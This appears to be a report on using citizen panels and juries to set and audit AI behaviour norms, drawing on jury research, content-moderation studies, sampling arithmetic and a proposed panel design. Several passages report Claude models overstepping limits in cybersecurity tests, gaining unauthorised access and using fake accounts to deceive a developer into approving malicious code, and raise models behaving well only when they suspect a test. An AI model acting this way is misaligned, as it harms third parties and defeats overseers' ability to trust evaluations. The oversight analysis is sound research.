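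An experiment could measure how much power editors have. Twenty panels of twelve people could discuss the same set of requests to a chatbot, and five editors could each write a rule from every panel's transcript, for a total of 100 rules. The editors would include company staff, independent editors, and AI systems that combine opinions in different ways. Readers who didn't know where the rules came from would use each rule to decide which of the same 50 requests the chatbot should answer.

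Researchers would then count how many decisions changed when a different editor used the same transcript, when the same editor used a different panel's transcript, and when the same editor used the transcript without one participant's contributions. Some editors would also need to write the same rule twice, because a few decisions would change by chance. If changing the editor altered more decisions than removing any participant did, editors would have more influence than any participant. If it altered more decisions than changing the whole panel did, editors would have more influence than the public the panel was meant to represent.

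The experiment would not measure the effect of choosing the agenda, because every panel would discuss the same requests. To measure it, researchers could have different organisers each choose the requests for comparable panels, then test all the resulting rules on the same set of requests.

Researchers could start part of this work without recruiting anyone, because Tessler and colleagues have published their questions and participants' feedback. They could remove one person's opinion from a group, generate the statement again and see how much it changes. They could then put the opinion back, change the rule for combining rankings, and compare the two effects.

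## Could panels audit how an AI behaves?

A panel that audits an AI, like a trial jury, applies a rule to a record of conduct and reaches a finding. The closest tests of this idea come from social media, where researchers have asked groups of users, or software that imitates users, to judge disputed posts.

### What an audit shares with a trial

Suppose the norm is "do not ask users to justify a lawful business". A user requests a business plan for a tobacco company, and the model begins by asking who the customers will be. The panel must decide whether that was an ordinary planning question or a demand for justification. Members may disagree, but only about this one reply, which researchers can show to a second panel to see whether it reaches the same finding.

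Auditing still involves some rule-writing. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* explains that judges clarify a rule each time they apply it to a new situation, and that later judges treat those decisions as precedents. If a panel finds that asking about customers breaks the norm and the developer trains the model on that finding, the panel has made the norm stricter. Organisers could limit this by letting members answer "the norm doesn't settle this" as well as "breach" or "no breach".

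A jury decides whether a defendant broke the law on a particular occasion, but an audit of an AI model has to establish how often the model breaks a norm. A developer can give a model the same task many times, which nobody can do with a crime. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, repeatedly on a cybersecurity exercise in which it was supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Someone who read one run at random would have had a 79 per cent chance of seeing no such actions.

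### What the panel would need to see

The panel would need full transcripts, including any hidden instructions from the company whose product uses the model. A chatbot run by a stop-smoking charity, for example, might have good reason to question someone about a tobacco business. If the AI can act as well as talk, the panel would also need a record of its actions, such as the files it opened and the messages it sent, because the AI's own summary may leave something out.

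Members also need to know what else the model could have done. Otherwise they might blame a model for failing to call the police when it had no way of contacting anyone. Organisers could show members several other replies the model gave to the same prompt, and have a specialist explain which actions were possible.

Finally, somebody has to contest the developer's account. In court, each side can question the other's witnesses and demand documents. In an AI audit, the developer would usually have written the norm, kept the records and employed the people who understand them. An independent evaluator or a users' group could argue the other side, but only if it could ask for records the developer had not volunteered. It would help most by examining the developer's methods, because jurors often miss flaws in a test.

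### Digital juries for social media posts

In 2020, Jenny Fan and Amy Zhang proposed that social media platforms give disputed posts to digital juries, groups of users who decide whether a post should stay up. They built two versions, one in which jurors voted without discussion and one in which they deliberated. The jurors considered this process fairer than platforms' usual procedures, but disagreed about whether the platform should have to follow their verdicts.

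Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, also expected juries to seem more legitimate than expert panels, but found that expert panels seemed more legitimate. They showed 93 American Facebook users four decisions each about posts that might count as incitement to violence, hate speech or misinformation. They had picked nine posts on which people disagreed strongly. For each decision, they randomly varied whether the post stayed up and whether participants were told that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, an expert panel or a digital jury. Participants then answered five questions about trust, fairness and similar matters, which gave a legitimacy score from 5 to 25.

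Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries and 1.8 points higher than algorithms. Juries and algorithms did not differ significantly. Participants' own opinions of the post mattered more than who made the decision. Each step towards agreeing with the decision added about 1.9 points.

The two studies may conflict because Fan and Zhang asked people who had served on a jury, while Pan and colleagues asked people who had only read a short description of one. In the second group, 36 per cent named the jury as the least impartial of the four processes, compared with 8 per cent for the expert panel. They may have pictured the jurors as the other users they meet on Facebook. A developer that hopes a lay audit will reassure the public would probably have to show people how the panel works, and would still struggle to convince those who disliked the finding. Both studies measured how people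 perceived the process, so neither shows whether digital juries apply a platform's rules accurately.

### Predicting how a jury would vote

Human panels are too slow to judge millions of replies. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) tried predicting how panels would vote instead. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated by five people from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). When the researchers reduced the ratings to "toxic" or "not toxic", raters disagreed 36 per cent of the time. A standard AI classifier trained on such data learns to give the majority's view as its only answer.

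With jury learning, the user specifies the makeup of a jury, for example six women and six men. The software draws twelve matching people from the 17,280 raters and predicts how each would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the comment's content, with a recommender system like those that predict which films a person will like. The recommender learns from each rater's past ratings and from those of others in the same demographic groups. The software averages the twelve predictions, repeats the process with many other juries of the same makeup, and reports the median result.

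It also reports how often those juries would disagree. If 85 per cent would call a comment toxic, the developer can use that figure to estimate quickly how consistent verdicts would be from panel to panel. The estimate leaves out discussion, which can change a close vote.

The predictions missed individuals' ratings by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier. An error of 0.62 could still change many votes, because any rating of 1 or more counted as toxic. Most raters had judged only 20 comments, so the software had little data on each person. Predicting their opinions of a long chatbot conversation would probably be harder.

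Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries. The share of non-white members in the moderators' juries was 2.9 times that in the original data, and these juries changed 14 per cent of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues want developers to make this choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever happened to label the data. But an AI company auditing its own model could try different juries until one cleared the model, and the software can find the smallest change in a jury's composition that would reverse its decision. An outside body could prevent this by setting the composition before anyone sees the results.

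### Language models as jurors

Researchers have since used language models as jurors without basing them on particular people's votes. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) introduces JuryBench, a set of controversial criminal cases for testing such jurors. The researchers varied the jurors' profiles and the defendant's background and emotional appeals. The simulated jurors stuck to early impressions, and their ideology and affinity with the defendant influenced their decisions. A statement by the defendant could help or backfire. Legal psychologists have reported similar patterns in people.

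This is weak evidence that the models could replace a human panel. A simulated juror might respond to the same influences as a person and still convict twice as often. Language models were probably trained on a good deal of jury research, so they may reproduce its findings without predicting what people would do in a new case. The researchers didn't simulate deliberation, and they warn that the results may change when companies update the models. A better test for auditing would be to give the same transcripts to human and simulated panels and compare their findings, using cases too recent to be in the models' training data.

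An AI juror may also share blind spots with the AI it is judging, especially if one company trained both. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk that its models are misaligned, meaning that they have harmful aims or tendencies. Such a review might catch mistakes, but it isn't independent. Simulated jurors would be more useful for sorting transcripts, for instance by picking out those that people are likely to disagree about, so that a human panel could focus on them.

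### When the panel knows how the story ended

Many of the conversations that people want audited will be ones that ended badly, which exposes panels to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. *When A Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) describes an experiment about a city that could pay people to tend a bridge through the winter in case of a flood. Of those who judged the question in advance, 24 per cent said the city should pay. Others, who judged it as jurors after a flood had wrecked the bridge, gave significantly higher estimates of how likely the flood had been, and more than half of them thought the city should have paid.

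In *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, Hastie and colleagues tested how hindsight affects decisions about punitive damages. They showed jury-eligible citizens a video about a railroad with a section of track that officials had declared hazardous. Some participants decided whether the railroad should obey an order to stop running trains there. Others learned that an accident had followed and decided whether the railroad was liable for punitive damages. Those who knew about the accident judged the railroad more harshly, even though punitive damages are meant for reckless conduct, which should be harder to establish than a need for caution.

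Researchers disagree about what courts should do. Hastie and W. Kip Viscusi argued that juries are likely to set punitive damages badly, largely because jurors cannot avoid hindsight bias. Lempert, in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, called this a failed case for reform, and Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that Lempert had misdescribed their research. Replacing jurors with professionals may not help much. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises an experiment in which judges who knew the outcome thought the harm more foreseeable and were more likely to find negligence. Specialist auditors could easily have the same bias.

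Laboratory attempts to talk people out of hindsight bias have mostly failed, and courts can't hide the outcome from jurors. The Jury Expert, a publication on trial psychology, notes that jurors know something bad happened because otherwise there would be no trial.

An AI audit can hide the outcome of a conversation from panel members. Suppose a user asked a chatbot for the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, received an accurate answer and later took an overdose. Organisers could end the transcript at the chatbot's answer and mix it with nine similar conversations in which nobody came to harm. If members who don't know the outcomes accept all ten answers, while members who do know them condemn only the one that preceded the overdose, hindsight is the likely reason. Hiding the outcome won't work for a case that members recognise from the news. It would also be a mistake if the panel were reviewing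 the norm the chatbot followed, because overdoses are evidence about whether that norm is good.

### How many transcripts would a panel have to read?

A model can break a norm too rarely for a panel to notice. If it does so in a proportion p of conversations, and the panel reads n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains no breach is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a breach occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a panel that reads 200 transcripts has a 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82 per cent, chance of seeing no breach. It would need to read about 3,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

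| How often the model breaks the norm | Chance that 200 transcripts contain no breach | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Almost zero | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 13% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | About 30,000 |

If a panel finds no breaches in 200 random transcripts, it can be fairly confident only that the true breach rate is below about 1.5 per cent. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still commit up to about 15,000 breaches daily.

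Reading 3,000 transcripts at three minutes each takes 150 hours, six times what each member of Snohomish County's assembly gave. Twelve members could divide the work and finish in twelve and a half hours each, but then only one person would judge each transcript, and individual readers make mistakes. If they wrongly flagged 1 per cent of acceptable replies, they would report about 30 false breaches alongside the three real ones. The whole panel would have time to discuss those 33 transcripts.

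Even this won't work for the most serious failures. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them with an AI-run search of about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company noticed the gap while gathering material for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

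If each incident occupied one transcript, a random sample would have needed more than half of the 481 million transcripts to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one incident. A panel therefore has to rely on someone else's search, and cannot tell from the results what that search missed. The panel could ask to read some unflagged transcripts, but this would reveal only common failures.

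### Even specialists depend on what the developer discloses

METR's work shows how much access matters. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR kept its conclusions.

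The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A lay panel that read only the public version would have had no reason to reach that view, however carefully it deliberated.

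METR had much more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen extensive private data agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. They also thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold that Anthropic had set.

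Greater access did not let the public check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a legitimate concern, but the redactions mean readers must trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR said often had several plausible interpretations.

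METR had the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. A lay panel would need at least the same right, and it would also need to be able to ask questions. During METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), follow-up questions brought out unpublished evidence and led Anthropic to revise its report. Panel members might not know which technical questions to ask, which is another reason to give them an independent specialist.

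### Which questions suit a lay panel?

Lay panels are best suited to judging how a norm's ordinary words apply to behaviour that members can read for themselves. For example, people don't need technical training to judge whether a warning is clear enough for a worried parent. When a norm depends on what a reasonable person would think, a varied group of ordinary people may judge better than a few engineers. Specialists should handle questions that require measurement, technical knowledge or access to the model's internal workings.

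| Audit question | Who should answer it |
|---|---|
| Did this reply lecture the user? | A lay panel |
| Did the AI go beyond what the user had authorised? | A lay panel, once specialists have explained what the AI did |
| Did this medical answer leave out a dangerous drug interaction? | Doctors or pharmacists |
| How often does the model break the norm? | Statisticians design the sample, and a lay panel can judge the transcripts |
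| Did the search for incidents miss any records? | Specialists with access to the developer's systems |
| Would the model behave the same way if it did not suspect a test? | Specialists, who may not be able to answer it confidently either |

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Specialists had to reconstruct what happened from the logs. Twelve members of the public could then have decided whether an instruction to complete a cybersecurity exercise authorised the model to deceive a stranger.

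Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the UK institute disagree over whether this was because training had improved or because the models realised they were being evaluated. A panel could not have settled this disagreement. Reading more transcripts might not help, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test can produce the same transcript as one that always behaves well.

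## Which procedures make panels more reliable?

Researchers have tested many of the choices an organiser has to make, such as how many people to recruit and how they should vote. Most have small or uncertain effects on verdicts. These choices more often affect how thoroughly members discuss the evidence, whether they reach a decision, and how satisfied they are with it.

### Six members or twelve?

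In 1970 the US Supreme Court let Florida use six-person juries in criminal trials, on the assumption that six jurors would perform as well as twelve. Michael Saks and Mollie Weighner Marti tested this assumption in 1997 by combining 17 studies, nine of real juries and eight of mock juries. Together, the studies covered 2,061 juries and about 15,000 jurors. Smith and Saks (2008), in *The Case for Overturning Williams v. Florida and the Six-Person Jury*, summarise the results:

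| Measure | Juries of 12 compared with juries of 6 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members of minority groups | More likely to include at least one | No study found the opposite |
| Length of deliberation | Longer, by 44 minutes in real juries | All but one study |
| Memory of the evidence | More accurate | Only two studies |
| Hung juries | More common | 11 of 15 studies |
| Consistency of verdicts | No significant difference | Mock juries only |

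Consistency here means how often a jury's verdict matched the most common verdict among juries hearing the same case. Larger juries were slightly more consistent, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The case for larger juries is stronger when they have to choose a number. In a 2002 experiment with 567 people, Irwin Horowitz and Kenneth Bordens found that punitive awards varied more among juries of six than among juries of twelve. The larger juries also recalled more of the relevant evidence. Their main disadvantage is that talkative members take up a bigger share of the conversation.

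The 2001 review by Devine and colleagues reports that larger juries hung less often, but this appears to be a mistake. The review's table of starting splits mostly matches the results of Saks and Marti, who found the opposite. Of the juries of twelve that began 10–2 for conviction, 35 per cent hung, compared with 14 per cent of the juries of six that began 5–1. The 35 per cent figure is rough because it is based on only 17 juries.

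The dissenters made up a sixth of the jury in both cases, but in the larger juries each had an ally. Smith and Saks point out that the studies the Supreme Court relied on had found that a lone dissenter gives in much more easily than one of a pair. The Court had nonetheless assumed that only the proportion of dissenters mattered. When the majority favoured acquittal, Devine and colleagues' table shows no advantage from having an ally. About 7 per cent of those juries hung, whether they began 2–10 or 1–5.

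If 20 per cent of the public opposes a proposed norm for an AI, a random panel of twelve has a 73 per cent chance of including at least two opponents, while a panel of six has a 34 per cent chance.

Smaller juries are also less likely to include minority groups. *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Petitioner* (Calabresi, Diamond and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 277 civil trials in Cook County, Illinois, where 25 per cent of potential jurors were Black. About 28 per cent of the six-person juries had no Black members, compared with 2 per cent of the twelve-person juries. The brief is advocacy for a challenge to Florida's six-person juries that the Supreme Court agreed to hear in June 2026 (ABC News, *Supreme Court will decide whether criminal cases must have 12 jurors*, 2026), and Saks and Smith are among the brief's twelve signatories. However, we would expect a difference of this kind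 from basic probability.

### Who should sit on the panel?

Mixed panels seem to discuss a case more thoroughly than uniform ones, even when both reach the same verdicts. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Sommers had 29 six-person mock juries, 14 all white and 15 racially mixed, deliberate on the trial of a Black defendant. The participants were people on jury duty, according to Tufts Journal's *Informed decisions*.

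The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information, only partly because of what the Black jurors contributed. White jurors also cited more facts and made fewer errors when they sat on a mixed jury. The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reports that the two kinds of jury reached similar verdicts, but the experiment had so few juries that it could have missed a moderate difference in verdicts.

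In this experiment, the defendant was Black and the victims were white, so jurors had an obvious reason to think about race. The experiment doesn't show whether racial diversity would improve a discussion of how an AI should give medical advice, for example. For many norms, a mix of attitudes may matter more. Devine and colleagues describe a 1984 study in which mock juries that included people both willing and unwilling to impose the death penalty remembered the evidence better than juries made up only of people willing to impose it.

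A jury's makeup can also affect its verdict. In several studies, juries were more lenient towards defendants who resembled them when the evidence was weak, and often harsher when it was strong. A panel of mostly keen AI users might likewise judge a chatbot more leniently in unclear cases.

### Should members take notes and ask questions?

Courts have traditionally expected jurors to sit and listen. Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod tested note-taking and juror questions in two field experiments with real juries, one in Wisconsin and one across the United States. Jurors generally took notes when allowed. Those who could ask questions usually asked no more than three per trial, mostly about the meaning of legal terms, and judges and lawyers did not object.

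The benefits of letting jurors take notes and ask questions are less clear. Devine and colleagues found no study linking either practice to conviction rates, and would not expect such a link, because understanding the evidence better should not systematically favour either side. There were anecdotal reports that questions helped in complicated cases and that jurors who took notes participated more. Devine and colleagues conclude that any improvement in deliberation may be modest and limited to long or complex trials. Still, both practices are cheap and apparently harmless, so an organiser has little reason to forbid them.

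### Discuss the evidence first, or vote first?

Researchers call juries verdict-driven if they vote at once and then argue about the verdict, and evidence-driven if they go through the evidence before anyone takes sides. Evidence-driven juries were slightly more common in Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's 1983 study, while another study found an even split.

Discussing the evidence first seems sensible, because people who have publicly taken a side may find it harder to change their minds. But the juries in these studies chose their own deliberation style, so differences between them could reflect the people or the case rather than the style. Devine and colleagues list deliberation style among the subjects that need more research.

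There is better evidence that a panel's answer can depend on how it breaks up a question. In 1991 Tatsuya Kameda had mock juries decide a civil case with two legal tests, and assigned each jury one of two deliberation styles. One style led to more findings of liability than the other when both tests had to be met, and to fewer when meeting either was enough.

Simple arithmetic can produce a reversal like this. Suppose a rule forbids political messages that are both personally targeted and manipulative. Of twelve panel members, eight think a certain message is targeted and eight think it is manipulative, but only four think it is both. If the panel votes on each part separately, both parts pass 8–4 and it finds a breach. If it votes on the whole question, it finds no breach, also by 8–4. Organisers therefore need to decide before the discussion which vote will count.

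The order of the questions also matters. In a 1984 experiment, mock juries considered three charges against the same defendant. They convicted more often on the middle charge when they started with the most serious charge than when they started with the least serious. A panel that begins with the most alarming thing an AI might do could become stricter about everything that follows, so different panels should get the questions in different orders.

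### How should members vote?

Members should probably vote at the same time, because hearing other people's votes can change their own. In the 1988 experiment on voting order, if the first three votes in an evenly split jury of six were all "guilty", the fourth juror, who favoured acquittal, was five times as likely to switch as a juror in a group that voted simultaneously. This happened when the vote came before any discussion, but not when it came five minutes in. Jurors who favoured conviction were more likely to switch after three votes for acquittal, whether the vote came before the discussion or during it.

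It is harder to say whether votes should be secret. Devine and colleagues describe a 1985 study in which secrecy was unrelated to the verdict in clear cases. In close cases, public voting made juries of six hang less often and juries of twelve hang more often. One possible reason is that a public vote isolates a lone dissenter in a small group but shows dissenters in a larger group that they have allies. The researchers measured how close a case was by how long the jury took, so this result needs some caution. On a panel on AI values, secrecy also spares members from having to defend an embarrassing opinion about sex or politics.

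Repeated votes have no clear benefit. One study found that juries polled at regular intervals were somewhat less likely to hang, while another found that they took longer and hung more often.

### Should the panel split into small groups?

Small groups give quiet members more chance to speak, but they can also turn a minority of the whole panel into a majority within one group. In Kameda and Sugimori's experiment, juries split 4–2 in favor of a death sentence never chose death if the two dissenters had first met in the same group of three.

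The researchers put the dissenters together deliberately, but dissenters would often end up together by chance. If a panel of six is split 4–2 and divided at random into two groups of three, the two dissenters will be in the same group 40 per cent of the time. Organisers could reduce the influence of any one grouping by forming new groups for each session. In the research that Devine and colleagues reviewed, nobody tested this remedy on juries.

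### Does everyone have to agree?

Juries that must reach a unanimous verdict deliberate longer and fail to agree more often. Juries that need only, say, ten out of twelve jurors to agree vote fewer times and tend to stop talking once they have the required number. The unanimity rule's effect on verdicts seems to be small and may appear only when the evidence is fairly balanced.

Jurors who had to agree unanimously tended to be more satisfied and more confident that they were right. A developer should not treat this as evidence that they were right, since people who have argued until everyone agreed may feel confident because no one is left to disagree.

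Organisers can also get agreement by asking for it. Judges sometimes give a deadlocked jury an instruction known as the "dynamite charge", which urges jurors to try again. In a 1993 experiment, evenly divided mock juries that heard it finished sooner and hung less often, and jurors in the minority were more likely to change their votes. A facilitator who tells a panel that it needs to make a recommendation within an hour might have the same effect.

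A panel setting a behaviour norm has less need than a jury to press for unanimity. A hung jury may mean another trial, but a divided panel can report how its members voted and why.

### What organisers of citizens' juries have learned

Citizens' juries provide more evidence about running a panel for several days, though it comes mostly from the people who run them. *Learnings from Democracy in Geelong* (Carson, 2018) reviews a jury of 100 people in Geelong, Australia. The state government had dismissed the city's council and asked residents how a future council should represent them. Carson is research director of the newDemocracy Foundation, which designed the process and selected the jurors.

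The jurors met five times over four months, for 35 hours. Attendance held up for four meetings, then fell substantially at the fifth, which organisers had added in the middle of the summer holidays. Carson also blames hostile coverage in the local press, whose reporters never attended a session. Carson argues that people who dislike the process usually leave after the first meeting, so something outside the jury must have caused the later drop. That is plausible, but tiredness after 30 hours of meetings could have contributed.

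Time pressure caused friction towards the end. Carson now recommends scheduling four days from the start instead of three with an optional fourth. This recommendation and the OECD's, which is at least four days, are based on experience rather than an experiment that compared panels of different lengths.

The jurors chose their own experts and read written submissions, but they were less interested in the submissions because few of the writers came in person. In a debriefing, jurors praised exercises in critical thinking. Carson describes a turning point when the jurors realised they could reach a sound decision from biased sources, as long as they recognised the bias.

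The facilitators also changed how they tested the final wording. They had previously asked individuals how comfortable they were with each recommendation. In Geelong, small groups discussed their support and objections and negotiated changes, and the facilitators then checked whether 80 per cent of the room supported the result. Carson says this is now the facilitators' standard practice. The group discussion probably improves the text, but people who have to convince their group may decide not to raise their objections.

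The state government adopted 12 of the jury's 13 recommendations, and about 27 jurors went to meet members of parliament before the vote on the legislation. Carson treats the jurors' commitment as a mark of quality. It is good evidence that they believed in their recommendations, but it doesn't show that another 100 people would have made the same ones.

### A design for one contested norm

A developer might want to know whether its assistant should write targeted political persuasion. OpenAI has said that the people in its 2025 study had no reason to consider the danger of such persuasion when they ranked replies to a single prompt. A panel could consider it directly, and the design below would also show whether different panels agreed.

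The organisers recruit 120 people whose backgrounds and opinions on the subject roughly match the public's, and randomly divide them into ten panels of twelve. Another 120 people answer the same two surveys without deliberating, so that the organisers can tell how much opinions change just because people answer twice.

Each panel member privately rates five requests from 0 ("the assistant should never do this") to 8 ("the assistant should always do this"). One request is for a leaflet aimed at all the pensioners in a town. Another is for 5,000 messages, each written to exploit a fear that a particular voter has mentioned online. The panels then hear from advocates on both sides, who have checked the briefing for bias. After that, the panels discuss the requests in different orders and rate them again.

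Next, each panel amends a draft rule. Five panels start with this one:

*Help people write political messages for the public or for broad groups, such as pensioners. Don't use information about an individual to write a political message aimed at that person.*

The other five start with a more permissive draft:

*Help people write political messages, including messages aimed at individual voters. Don't make false claims or hide who is sending the message.*

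If the two sets of panels end up with different rules even though their ratings were similar, the organisers' drafts are influencing the result.

One member of each panel is chosen by lot, so that panels don't simply send their most confident member. These members work as a group with an independent editor to combine the amendments into a single text. All 120 participants then apply the text to the five requests and say privately whether they like it, can live with it or cannot accept it. If fewer than 80 per cent can at least live with it, or if the text forbids something that most participants rated as acceptable, the group revises it once. People who still cannot accept it write down their reasons, which the developer publishes alongside the rule.

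| Step | Hours per person | Reason | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form ten panels of 12 | None | One small panel can easily start with an unrepresentative majority, and dissenters need allies | Probability and jury studies; using ten panels is an inference |
| Rate requests privately | 0.5 | Bounded scales give more repeatable answers than unbounded ones | Experiments on punitive damages |
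| Hear both sides, take notes and ask questions | 6 | These practices may help with complex material and seem harmless | Weak evidence from real juries |
| Discuss before voting, with a facilitator and changing small groups | 8 | Early votes and fixed groups can create local majorities | Mostly inference |
| Rate the requests again, secretly and simultaneously | 0.5 | People switch after hearing several opposing votes in a row | Jury experiments for simultaneous voting; secrecy is an inference |
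| Amend a plain-language rule | 5 | People understand plain instructions better | Strong for comprehension; inference for drafting |
| Check the final wording and record objections | 4 | Editors can change what participants meant | Practice in Geelong for the 80 per cent test; inference for the minority statement |

Each member would spend four six-hour days, so the panels would need 2,880 participant-hours. The ten-person drafting group would add about 40 hours, and the comparison group another 60 if each survey took 15 minutes. The total of 2,980 hours is nearly three times what Snohomish County's residents spent on more than 50 proposals. At the £100 a day that jurors in Manchester and Coventry received, paying the panel members would cost about £48,000, not including facilitators, recruitment and venues.

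### Reading the results

The organisers can use the ratings to check whether discussion drove the panels apart. If s is the standard deviation of individual ratings and n is the number of people on a panel, random assignment alone should make the panels' averages vary with a standard deviation of about

s / √n

With s = 2 and n = 12, this is 0.58. Suppose the figure after discussion is 1.2, while individual ratings are as spread out as before. Members of the same panel have then influenced one another so much that the 120 participants provide only about as much information on average opinion as 28 people who had never met.

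The developer also needs to decide in advance how many of the ten panels must agree for the answer to count as clear. If each panel were equally likely to decide for or against a request, at least nine would agree about 2 per cent of the time, so nine out of ten is a reasonable standard.

This standard is demanding, however. If each panel simply kept its starting majority, a norm with 80 per cent public support would pass about 98 per cent of the time, but one with 60 per cent support would pass only about 10 per cent of the time. Failures would often be due to divided opinion rather than poor work by the panels. The developer could still average the private ratings to choose a default, but it should publish the split and not claim that the public had settled the question.

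If the budget is too small, the developer should shorten the meetings before cutting the number of panels. No experimental evidence shows that a fourth day improves the answer, but with a single panel of twelve, the developer cannot tell whether another panel would have agreed. Cutting the meetings from four days to two would save 1,440 hours and still leave ten panels to compare.
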